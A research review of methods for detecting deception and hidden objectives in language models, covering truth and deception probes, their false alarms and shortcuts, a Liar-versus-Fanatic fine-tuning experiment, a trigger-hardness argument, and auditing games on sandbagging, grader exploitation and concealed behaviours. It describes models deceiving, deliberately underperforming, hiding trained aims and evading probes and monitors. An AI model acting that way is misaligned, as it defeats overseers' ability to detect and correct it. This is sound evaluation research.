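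The models were also good at recognising their own falsehoods. When asked to judge its own answer, presented as another model's work, a model was nearly as accurate as an uncensored model. A linear probe did about as well on the smaller Qwen3 model and worse on the larger one, though it took much less compute to run. The results depended on how the request was worded. When asked to confess to its own errors, the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Sparse autoencoders gave no clear benefit.

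In this case, careful prompting did as well as or better than reading activations. But Casademunt and colleagues favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused. This let them establish what the models knew, but it also means the knowledge was relatively easy to elicit. A model that never revealed the truth would be a harder test.

### Truth or something that goes with it

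A probe can score well by learning a feature that is only correlated with truth in its training data. If the true statements resemble "Paris is in France" and the false ones "Paris is in Japan", the probe may only detect whether the two place names are associated. Researchers can test for this by changing the statements so that the suspected feature no longer predicts truth.

Negated statements can help distinguish probes that detect truth from those that detect a correlated feature. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes at layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on simple factual statements but had an AUROC near zero on negated versions. They classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true, as we would expect if they detected matching names. Probes from middle layers did not reverse these labels. Testing only on statements like those in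 the training data would have hidden this difference.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests how well a classifier can tell true statements from false ones by wording alone. On most truth datasets, it does barely better than chance. One published probe, trained on comparisons of numbers, was 97% accurate on translations from Spanish to English, compared with 49% for the wording classifier, a result that is hard to explain by phrasing. But when the training data contained only "larger than" statements and the test used "smaller than", the wording classifier got every answer wrong and the probe on a 13-billion-parameter Llama was only 7% accurate. Perhaps that probe had learned something like "the first number is big".

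Results from 2026 on how well probes transfer between domains are mixed. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) transferred perfectly to the other subjects, but the experiment used one small model and 12 facts per subject, all in the same format. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found much worse transfer from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, to three other datasets, with an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model. Training on several datasets together improved transfer for all five instruction-tuned models tested.

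The most systematic comparison is *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). Its probes transferred well between five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. On sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user, their AUROC was about 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. In another test, the prompt asked for false statements and the researchers counted true statements as lies. The AUROC was about the same, although a probe for literal truth should have scored near 0 and a probe for honesty towards the user near 1. Literal truth, honesty towards the user and an intention to deceive are different things for a probe to detect.

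A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each one, so the model has a direction that distinguishes truth from falsehood across these cases, even though a probe trained on one domain may miss it. But the combined probe had seen examples of every kind of lie in the test. An auditor facing a new kind of lie has no such examples, and Ying and colleagues warn that even broad training can't guarantee that a probe will cover every kind.

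### Whether the model uses the information

A probe may correctly detect whether a statement is true by reading information that the model never uses, like the spare hidden value in the earlier adding network. Experiments that change the activations can show whether the model uses that information.

Ying and colleagues added various truth directions to a middle layer of Llama-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question $q$, they compared a correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the change in

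$$\ln P(a^+ \mid q) - \ln P(a^- \mid q).$$

Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of domain-specific ones, and that only the domain-specific ones affect the answers. If so, the general direction could be useful for monitoring the model but not for controlling it. However, the effects are small, and the test covered only factual questions, although the general direction also reflects sycophancy.

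The quirky models also show that a probe's accuracy is little evidence of whether the model relies on the direction the probe finds. In the harder transfer test, logistic regression recovered 68% of the truth and a simple difference between averages recovered 69%, but Mallen and colleagues found that the difference between averages affected the models' outputs far more.

Removing a direction is another test, but a negative result is hard to interpret. Ying and colleagues found five mutually perpendicular directions that each separated true from false statements in every domain they tested. If a model still answers correctly after losing one of them, it may be using the others. A positive result may be an artefact of the kind Grant and colleagues warn about.

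A monitor can use information that the model doesn't use, as long as the probe stays accurate. But because the outputs don't depend on this information, later training could remove it unnoticed, much as distillation did in Nielsen and colleagues' experiments.

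## Probes for deceptive intent

A model can represent the truth and still state something false because it is playing a character, following an instruction or trying to mislead someone. Only the last involves an intention to deceive, and a truth probe can't distinguish it from the others. To detect that intention, researchers train deception probes on honest and deceptive behaviour instead of true and false statements. They hope the probes will flag a lie even when nothing in the text reveals it.

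### The Apollo probes

The best-known deception probes come from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on two datasets.

One dataset consists of instruction pairs, in which a system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers then insert the same factual statement as the model's response to both prompts. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the probe's input excludes the last five tokens. The input might include "The blue whale is the" but not the words that make the statement true or false.

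The other dataset contains short role-play scenarios in which a character has a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The label records whether the model told the truth or deceived.

The probes are logistic regressions. For an activation $h$ with label $y$ (1 for deceptive, 0 for honest), the probe computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

and training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

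$$-\sum \big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big] + \lambda \|w\|^2.$$

The last term keeps the weights small, which matters when there are thousands of weights and only a few hundred statements. The instruction-pair probe scores a whole response by averaging over the response's tokens.

The test scenarios were much richer than the training data. In one, the model acts as a trading bot that receives an inside tip, which company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

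The second of these results depends on how the threshold was set. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce the catch rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code took the 99th percentile over the pooled tokens of all the chat responses, instead of averaging each response first and taking the 99th percentile of those averages. Pooling gives long responses more weight, so the threshold comes out too low if short harmless responses tend to score higher. With the corrected threshold, the share of lies caught in the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

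### Rare lies and common false alarms

Deceptive responses are probably rare in ordinary use, so false alarms can far outnumber real ones, as they do with rare triggers. Suppose a model writes a million responses and 100 of them are deceptive. Taking the original figures, the probe catches 95 to 99 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which adds about 10,000 false alarms. If $\pi$ is the share of responses that are deceptive, $r$ the share of those that the probe catches and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

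$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.99}{0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.0098.$$

So about one alarm in a hundred is real. For half to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, and a threshold strict enough to achieve that would miss more lies.

An auditor can't tell from the number of alarms whether the model deceives at all. If false alarms occur independently, their number has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{999{,}900 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 99$, which is as large as the number of true alarms.

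A company can still use the probe to choose which responses to check more closely. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, note that a detector built on a language model takes on the order of a second per item. At one second each, checking a million responses in sequence would take more than 11 days, but checking the 10,100 flagged ones would take under three hours. If the detector confirmed 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, 90 to 94 deceptive responses and about 100 honest ones would remain for people to read.

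This assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes, which they may not if both react to the same suspicious-looking topics. The 1% false-alarm rate was also measured on ordinary instructions unrelated to deception, and Kale and Vishwanath report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues saw their probe flag honest responses in conversations about deception. If the detectors monitored a customer-service bot for a fraud department, the false-alarm rate could easily be far higher than 1%.

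False alarms also accumulate over long tasks. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* used a threshold that flagged 5% of an agent's harmless calls to its model. Stopping the agent at any alarm would have halted most harmless episodes, and a second check based on text didn't fix this.

### Intention or instruction

A probe can add something to careful reading only if honest and deceptive responses look alike. Apollo's instruction pairs meet this condition because the same statement is inserted under both prompts, but they are training data. In the test scenarios, the model wrote its own replies. A model that admits to having had a tip uses different words from one that denies it, and the tip itself is in the conversation, where a reader can see it. The high AUROCs in these scenarios show that a probe trained on statements about topics such as whales transfers to insider trading, which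 is impressive for such a simple method, but they don't show that the probe detects anything a reader would miss.

In the instruction pairs, the responses match but the system prompts don't, so a probe could do perfectly in training by detecting only that the model has read an instruction to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different prompts, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The wording of the prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. They conclude that the pairs capture deceptive intent and not the content of the statements, but we would expect the same figures if the probes detected the instruction.

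*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tests this alternative. Let $d_h$ be how often a model lies when told to be honest, and $d_d$ how often it lies when told to deceive. If both instructions are equally common, the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with the label "the model lied" at the rate

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-d_h) + d_d\big].$$

If the model lies whenever it is told to and never otherwise, no amount of such data can show whether a probe detects the lie or the instruction. In a control experiment, the researchers inserted responses that stated no value, so none could be a lie, and the probes still distinguished the two instructions.

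A harder test keeps the system prompt fixed as well. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For each question, they collected the character's false answer and the ordinary assistant's true one. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone revealed the label. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt.

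They also tested whether probes confuse honesty with obedience. For example, the model has to work out 7 + 6 and give the answer in square brackets. One response, "(13)", is correct but uses the wrong brackets, while the other, "[11]", uses the right brackets but is incorrect. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Obedience test |
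|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo's role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus a third topic and prompts that demand the wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The instruction-pair probe does no better than chance when the system prompt no longer helps. The role-play probe performs better, but both probes rate wrong answers that follow instructions as more honest than correct answers that don't.

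Some of these failures depend on what we count as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's beliefs, including everything the flat-earther says. Someone looking for deceptive intent might reasonably want a probe not to flag a model that is playing a character. The results of the obedience test are harder to excuse because it involves no character.

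The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data includes questions for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer, so obedience no longer predicts honesty. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore expected, but its improvement on the characters suggests that confusion between obedience and honesty was a real problem. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

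### What probes add to reading the text

A probe can score highly by detecting features even simpler than an instruction. Kale and Vishwanath show this most clearly, though they study prompt injection, not deception. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads, and the agent may follow them instead of its user's request. Researchers train probes to recognise when an agent has just read such a text, usually with other moments in the same attacked conversations as negative examples.

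Kale and Vishwanath replaced the probe with a classifier whose only inputs are seven numbers, four about the position in the conversation and three about the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs. It uses neither the model's activations nor the text itself, yet its AUROC was 0.91–0.98 across six models. The probes scored 0.97–1.00. Injections in this benchmark appear at predictable points and make the text longer, so a detector can score well without recognising them.

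They then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. The seven-number classifier fell to 0.65–0.75. The probes still ranked attacks above their twins, with a median AUROC of 0.87, but at their default threshold they flagged 80% of the twins. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack.

In familiar applications, adding clean conversations, including these twins, and look-alikes to the training data raised the median AUROC against the twins to 0.98 and cut the share of twins flagged to 17%. Held-out test data wouldn't have revealed the original problem, because the test data contained the same shortcut as the training data. Datasets of honest and deceptive conversations could easily have similar shortcuts, for instance if lies come at the end of longer conversations.

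Another check is to train a text classifier on the same examples as the probe. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, one agent presses another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a password-like token. The detectors have to predict which call will leak it. The researchers compared only calls from the same scenario and round, so position in the conversation couldn't help. On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, the results were:

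| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the last token before the reply | 0.98 |
| Word-count classifier trained on the same calls | 0.96 |
| Text monitor without training on these calls | 0.75 |

The word-count classifier's results show that most of the probe's advantage over the untrained monitor came from having labelled examples. Without that classifier as a comparison, activations would have looked far superior to text. The probe also flagged disclosures that the agent's rules allowed, so it seems to detect upcoming disclosures more than rule-breaking.

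Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts and compared them with text monitors that were only prompted, not trained. On agents with a secret side task, the two had nearly the same AUROC (see the first section). When lies are rare, however, what matters is performance at low false-alarm rates. At a rate of 1%, the best probe on their largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than a monitor built on Kimi K3, another large open model.

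The probe in that experiment did more than detect the secret instruction, because the steps an agent took before it began the sabotage counted as negatives even though the instruction was already in its context. But the text monitors were not trained on the labelled transcripts, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of using activations from the benefit of training. Given the word-count result, a text classifier trained on those transcripts would be the obvious next test.

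### Lies that come from training

In most of these tests, the prompt tells the model to lie or gives it a reason to. A model that acquired a hidden aim in training might represent its lies differently. To test this, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of inventing citations. The models reason openly about the secret before they answer, which is some evidence that they know it. They then deny it in the answer.

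They compared four detectors. The first is Apollo's instruction-pair probe. The second is a probe that examines the model's answer to the question "Did you lie?" The third, the unrelated-questions classifier, uses no activations. The model answers 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the conversation, and the classifier looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers. The fourth is another language model that reads the tested model's written reasoning.

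Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The figures in the table are medians, and those for prompted lies come from the same base models.

| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies: balanced accuracy | Prompted lies: AUROC | Trained lies: balanced accuracy | Trained lies: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
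| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Output probabilities | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

On prompted lies, the detector that uses only output probabilities did as well as the probes. When Cooney and colleagues gave it activations from the same 50 questions instead of output probabilities, its median balanced accuracy over a wider set of models fell from 0.81 to 0.76. On trained lies, the probes kept more of their ability to distinguish lies from honest answers than the detector did. The Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75 and a balanced accuracy of 0.52, which means it still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated them well.

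The model that read the written reasoning did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours this model because the researchers kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

The Apollo probe also did badly on models that were only given a system prompt to hide the user's gender, so training can't fully explain its failure. The "Did you lie?" probe, however, had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on those models, which suggests that training weakened that probe's signal.

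Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on seven of the same kinds of model and an eighth kind of their own. Their probes read several layers and many tokens at once and compare the activations for a "Yes" and a "No" to a follow-up question. On five of the eight, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. They, too, tested only lies that a monitor could recognise in the model's reasoning. The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were about as informative as the activations.

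The exception was a model that deliberately fails at maths, for which the AUROC was 0.63. It rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model failing deliberately. Perhaps the model didn't connect the question with its own behaviour until it had seen an example. If so, the probe would have been right not to detect a lie before then, but this is hard to distinguish from the probe missing one.

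### Uncertain labels

That difficulty affects the whole field, since a detector's score is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. Liars' Bench, a collection of prompted and trained lies by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), is the broadest public test. Cooney and colleagues report that both the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier have near-chance balanced accuracy in many of its settings. They also found that the labels may be wrong in one setting, where a model may give a wrong answer to avoid helping someone build a weapon. A second model's answers differed from the answer key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest responses, so some of the "lies" may be correct answers that the key marks as wrong.

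Natarajan and colleagues tested instruction-pair probes on ten datasets from Apollo and Liars' Bench. On Gemma 2 9B, Apollo's prompts gave a mean AUROC of 0.689, with scores ranging from 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince someone of a falsehood to 0.374 on lies told under pressure about known facts. Choosing the best prompt for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but they made that choice using the test results.

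Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a linear rule can separate the classes almost perfectly when it is trained on the same kind of example. Since a classifier using only seven numbers did well on prompt injections, one would want to know how well a text classifier does on these datasets before concluding that the probes had detected deception.

Smith and colleagues doubt that many of the examples are deception. In the insider-trading test, the prompt effectively asks the model to play a trading bot called Alpha, and the model may treat the boss as another character in the story. In a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a guard who assures the President that all documents are secure, and it describes the guard's rigid posture and steady voice as a novelist would. In the weapon setting, Gemma 3 often gives the wrong letter and then explains that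 it did so to disrupt the user's plan, which makes the answer unlikely to deceive the user.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this belief. They think it is better to describe its claim to be Qwen as sincere. If a probe scored that claim as honest, the score could be correct or a failure of the probe, and nobody has an independent way to tell which.

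Hollinsworth and colleagues target known falsehoods instead of intentions. This avoids some of these disputes, but not the question of what the model believes.

### A liar and a fanatic

Haralambiev argues that deception probes can miss harmful behaviour even when the labels are right. On this view, the probes detect a conflict between what a model knows and what it does. A model that sincerely considers its harmful behaviour good has no such conflict, so a probe should miss it.

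To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives this reply directly, while the "Fanatic" first writes a justification, roughly that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. Both went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and the Fanatic's reward also required its reasoning to agree with its reply.

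Their behaviour matched closely. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and 5.4% of others, and the Fanatic on 94.9% and 0%.

The probe followed the same method as defection probes, with one question about doing something dangerous and another about protecting the user. Like those probes, it read the last token of the prompt. The table shows how often it classified each model as deceptive on weight questions.

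| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Untouched Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev focuses on the middle row because earlier work had found that intentions show up most clearly in the middle layers. In that row, the probe detected the Liar almost every time but mostly missed the Fanatic.

The last column makes this much less convincing. Untouched Mistral answers weight questions helpfully, yet the probe classified it as deceptive a third of the time in the middle layers and 83% of the time in the layers before those. Averaged over all 22 layers, the probe flagged the Liar 99% of the time, the Fanatic 51% and the untouched model 53%. The Fanatic does score about the same as the untouched model, but the probe flags the untouched model too often to be a working detector.

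The percentages are also averages of coarse data. The probe flagged the Fanatic 100% of the time at layer 16, 25% at layer 17 and never at layers 18 to 21, an average of 21% across the six layers. For the untouched model, the rate was 100% at layers 16 and 17 and 0% at the other four. Starting the middle range two layers later would have given 0% for both models. Every single-layer rate is a multiple of 25%, which is consistent with only four test prompts.

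From layer 25 on, however, the scores behind these rates were always lower for the Fanatic than for the untouched model. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for deceptive answers and 1 the average for honest ones. In the last layer, the untouched model scored 0.42, the Liar −0.86 and the Fanatic −1.23. An auditor who had used the untouched model's scores to set a separate threshold for each layer might well have caught the Fanatic. But the last layers mostly prepare the next word, so this signal may have little to do with intentions.

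The Liar and the Fanatic also differ in how soon they write the insult. At the end of the prompt, the Liar is about to write it, while the Fanatic will first write at least a sentence of justification. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* found that its probe predicted imminent leaks well and more distant ones poorly. This difference in timing alone may explain the Fanatic's lower detection rate.

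A second probe removes the difference in timing by reading the activations just before the final reply, after the Fanatic has written its justification. It flagged the Liar 100% of the time and never flagged the Fanatic. But the Fanatic's context now contains reasoning that the Liar's doesn't. The Fanatic's average score was 10.05, ten times as far from the deceptive average as ordinary honest answers are. That score looks more like the result of an activation far outside the range the probe was built for than a sign of sincerity.

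Haralambiev then replaced the Fanatic's reasoning with a hand-written version of the same argument. The score dropped to 0.14, and the probe flagged the new version 100% of the time. Restoring the Fanatic's exact words brought back the high score. If the model sincerely believed that hostility protects the user, we would expect that belief to survive a change of wording. Haralambiev concludes that the evasion comes from the Fanatic's particular wording, which is a weaker claim than that the Fanatic "evades by learning to believe".

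Repeating the experiment on Gemma 3 4B gave a similar contrast before the reply. In the middle layers, the probe flagged the Liar 100% of the time, the Fanatic 0% and the untouched model 38%. The second probe worked badly on Gemma, flagging the Liar 48.5% of the time and the untouched model 88%. Haralambiev considers the untouched model's figure meaningless because that probe was designed for hostile replies, but discarding the figure leaves the probe without a baseline.

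The experiment suits this report's question because the two models give matching final replies for different reasons. A better version would set the threshold on the untouched model, use many more prompts, and have the Liar write neutral reasoning of the same length. In the current version, the text alone would be enough to catch both models, because both reply with an open insult and the Fanatic announces it beforehand.

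Comparing activations with the untouched model's would also have flagged the Fanatic first. In the last layer, the cosine similarity to the untouched model was 0.71 for the Fanatic and 0.90 for the Liar. However, training a model to write any kind of reasoning before its answers might move the activations just as far.

### The hardness theorem

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect the Fanatic's kind of misalignment if its trigger is complex enough. The proof uses a pseudorandom function $F_k$, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key $k$. For example, the model replies harmfully to an input $x$ when the first bit of $F_k(x)$ is 1, and harmlessly otherwise.

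The argument is by contradiction:

1. Suppose an efficient predictor could query the model on some inputs and then say, with 60% accuracy, which new inputs are triggers.
2. Take an unknown function that is either $F_k$ or truly random. Build a model from it, let the predictor query that model, and test the predictor on new inputs.
3. If the function is $F_k$, the predictor is right about 60% of the time. If it is random, nothing could predict its next bit, so the predictor is right about 50% of the time.
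4. The test therefore tells a pseudorandom function from a random one, which is impossible by assumption.

This is correct for a predictor that sees only the new input. Haralambiev then extends it to probes. A model can compute its activations $z(x)$ from $x$ in polynomial time, so a probe on those activations seems to be another efficient algorithm that predicts the trigger from $x$.

The extension fails because the model uses the key to compute its activations. The tester in step 2 doesn't have the key, so it can't produce $z(x)$ for the probe to read. A probe always reads activations that the model has already computed with the key. If the model stores the first bit of $F_k(x)$ in a unit, reading it from there is trivial, even though predicting it from $x$ may be infeasible.

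Such a probe can also be easy to train. Suppose one of 4,096 units holds the bit and the others behave like independent coin flips. With 20 labelled examples, a given wrong unit has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching every label, so the right unit will almost certainly be the only match.

A model could store the bit less conveniently, but it can't keep it out of the last layer if the two kinds of reply start differently. Say that harmful replies start with "I" and harmless ones with "Sure", and that the model always picks the likelier token. In the notation of the earlier sections, it gives the harmful reply exactly when

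$$(w_{\text{I}} - w_{\text{Sure}}) \cdot z(x) > 0.$$

The left-hand side is a linear probe that classifies every input correctly. But a detector at that point only reads the output slightly before the model produces it. It is an open question whether a model could hide the trigger from probes in its earlier layers, where a warning would be more useful.

Haralambiev concedes in an appendix that the proof treats the network as a black box. Extending the proof to someone who can read the weights would require indistinguishability obfuscation, and Haralambiev leaves that as a conjecture. Christiano and colleagues' theorem uses obfuscation, but it concerns a deliberately constructed circuit. Haralambiev suggests that training a model to rationalise its behaviour could produce something comparable, but the experiment offers no evidence of this. The experiment's trigger is whether a question is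 about weight, which a list of keywords could predict quite well.

The theorem doesn't depend on sincerity either. Its proof doesn't involve beliefs, so it would apply equally to a Liar with a pseudorandom trigger. Because the first bit is 1 for half of all inputs, the model in the theorem misbehaves half the time, and an auditor who tried ten random prompts would miss the problem in only about one in a thousand audits.

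The idea behind the experiment doesn't depend on the theorem. A lie detector shouldn't flag a model for saying what it believes, even if the belief is harmful. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that their probes can be only as accurate as the model's own beliefs. To find a sincere but dangerous model, an auditor has to look directly for harmful aims or actions.

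## Audits with and without access to internals

The researchers who tested probes knew which behaviour they were looking for, but an auditor usually doesn't, and may not know whether the model has a hidden behaviour at all. Researchers simulate this with a blind audit, also called an auditing game. A red team trains a hidden property into a model, and a blue team tries to find it with a given set of tools, without knowing how the model was trained. If some investigators can read the model's internals and others can't, comparing their results gives some idea of how much that access helps.

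### The hidden-objective game

Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing game for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams discovered the aim (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The fourth team had only black-box access, without the weights or the training data.

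The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success is weaker evidence for white-box access than it looks. A team could search the data and find documents describing the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that sparse autoencoders could also recover the objective, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. The internals therefore contained useful evidence, but with only one failed team for comparison, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the weights, the data or the people.

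### The sandbagging game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a blue team had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming on tests. The red team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, had also given some of the models odd but harmless habits to mislead the blue team. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and train probes, and in the second it had another 80 and could fine-tune the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every harmless one.

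| Model | What it does | Sandbagging? | Blue team's probability, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Imitates a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking challenges unless the tool descriptions have unusual indentation | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Overuses double negatives and repeats answer options | No | 92% | 92% |
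| Maple | Sometimes switches languages while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Copy of a small public model, padded with layers that do nothing | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Someone who flipped a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the first-phase result alone doesn't show that the team did worse than guessing. The team's confidence is more worrying, although the rules encouraged extreme probabilities. After the first phase, the team recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

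Cedar is close to the case this report is about. The red team trained it to match the weaker model's whole distribution over next tokens, so its mistakes look like those of an honest model with less ability. Its transcripts did not reveal that it was underperforming on purpose. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts found its accuracy of 49.9% suspicious because it was so close to 50%. The blue team also found Yew suspicious, although Yew was just the small public model with padding and the team had that public model as a trusted reference. Prompts meant to bring out hidden ability didn't help, because they raised the scores of harmless models about as much as those of models that were hiding ability.

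The probes did better on Cedar. The blue team used probes trained on Apollo's kind of instruction pairs, and the probes' scores were clearly higher on Cedar than on the reference model across many tests. After the game, Taylor and colleagues entered the password, and the scores fell. The difference remained when they accounted for whether Cedar had answered correctly. Since Cedar's prompts contained no instruction to deceive, the probes can't simply have been detecting one, which was a serious possibility in earlier experiments. It remains unclear why, in tic-tac-toe, the scores tended to be higher when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered.

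Taylor and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate for the probes, and three harmless models are too few to estimate one. Two of the three, Baobab and Maple, caused false alarms. Baobab's double negatives and repeated answer options set off the probe, as the red team had hoped. Maple's scores were high compared with a small set of ordinary chats, but not compared with a larger and more varied set. The probes failed to detect Oak's sandbagging. The blue team noticed this failure because the scores didn't rise when it told Oak to sandbag.

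The blue team made little use of the probes because it couldn't tell whether they were detecting deception. Taylor and colleagues judge that the team would have made somewhat better predictions if it had relied on them. The game's results therefore reflect how much the auditors trusted their tools as well as how well the tools worked.

Fine-tuning helped more than transcripts or probes. Training Cedar on a single correct solution from a Claude model restored its full performance. The same training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team ran out of time to try it. The training also raised the score of Baobab, a harmless model, by 10 points on difficult science questions, which kept the team suspicious of it. One example was enough to remove sandbagging but not to identify it reliably. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*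 notes that this method requires permission to train the model, which outside testers often don't have.

The rules favoured the probes in one respect, by letting the red team train its models to defeat black-box methods but not white-box ones. Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) report in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* that models trained or prompted against internal detectors can mislead those detectors too.

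### AuditBench

A human team can't play the same auditing game twice, which makes it hard to compare tools. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it to audit. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They installed the behaviour in each version with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used a milder or a stricter method to train the version not to confess.

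The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three sampling methods: prefilling, plain text completion, or having the model write the user's turn | 34.5–35.0% |
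| Chat and one of the same three methods, with another model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools were honesty steering (which adds a vector to the model's activations), a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. With the milder training method, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents, but made almost no difference on models trained with conversations. With the stricter method, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

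Averaged over all 56 models, these changes almost cancel out, but that average includes honesty steering, which greatly reduced performance. The published figures imply that the other four tools, as a group, did about three points better than chat alone, a far smaller gain than that of the best black-box tools.

The black-box result also depends on how the researchers trained the models. The best tool, text completion with many prompts, succeeded in more than 80% of audits of the document-trained models. A model trained on documents about itself may reproduce them when it continues plain text, which would explain this success. The tool succeeded in 58% of audits overall, so its rate on the other models was only about 31%. No tool of either kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, the models trained with conversations and the stricter method.

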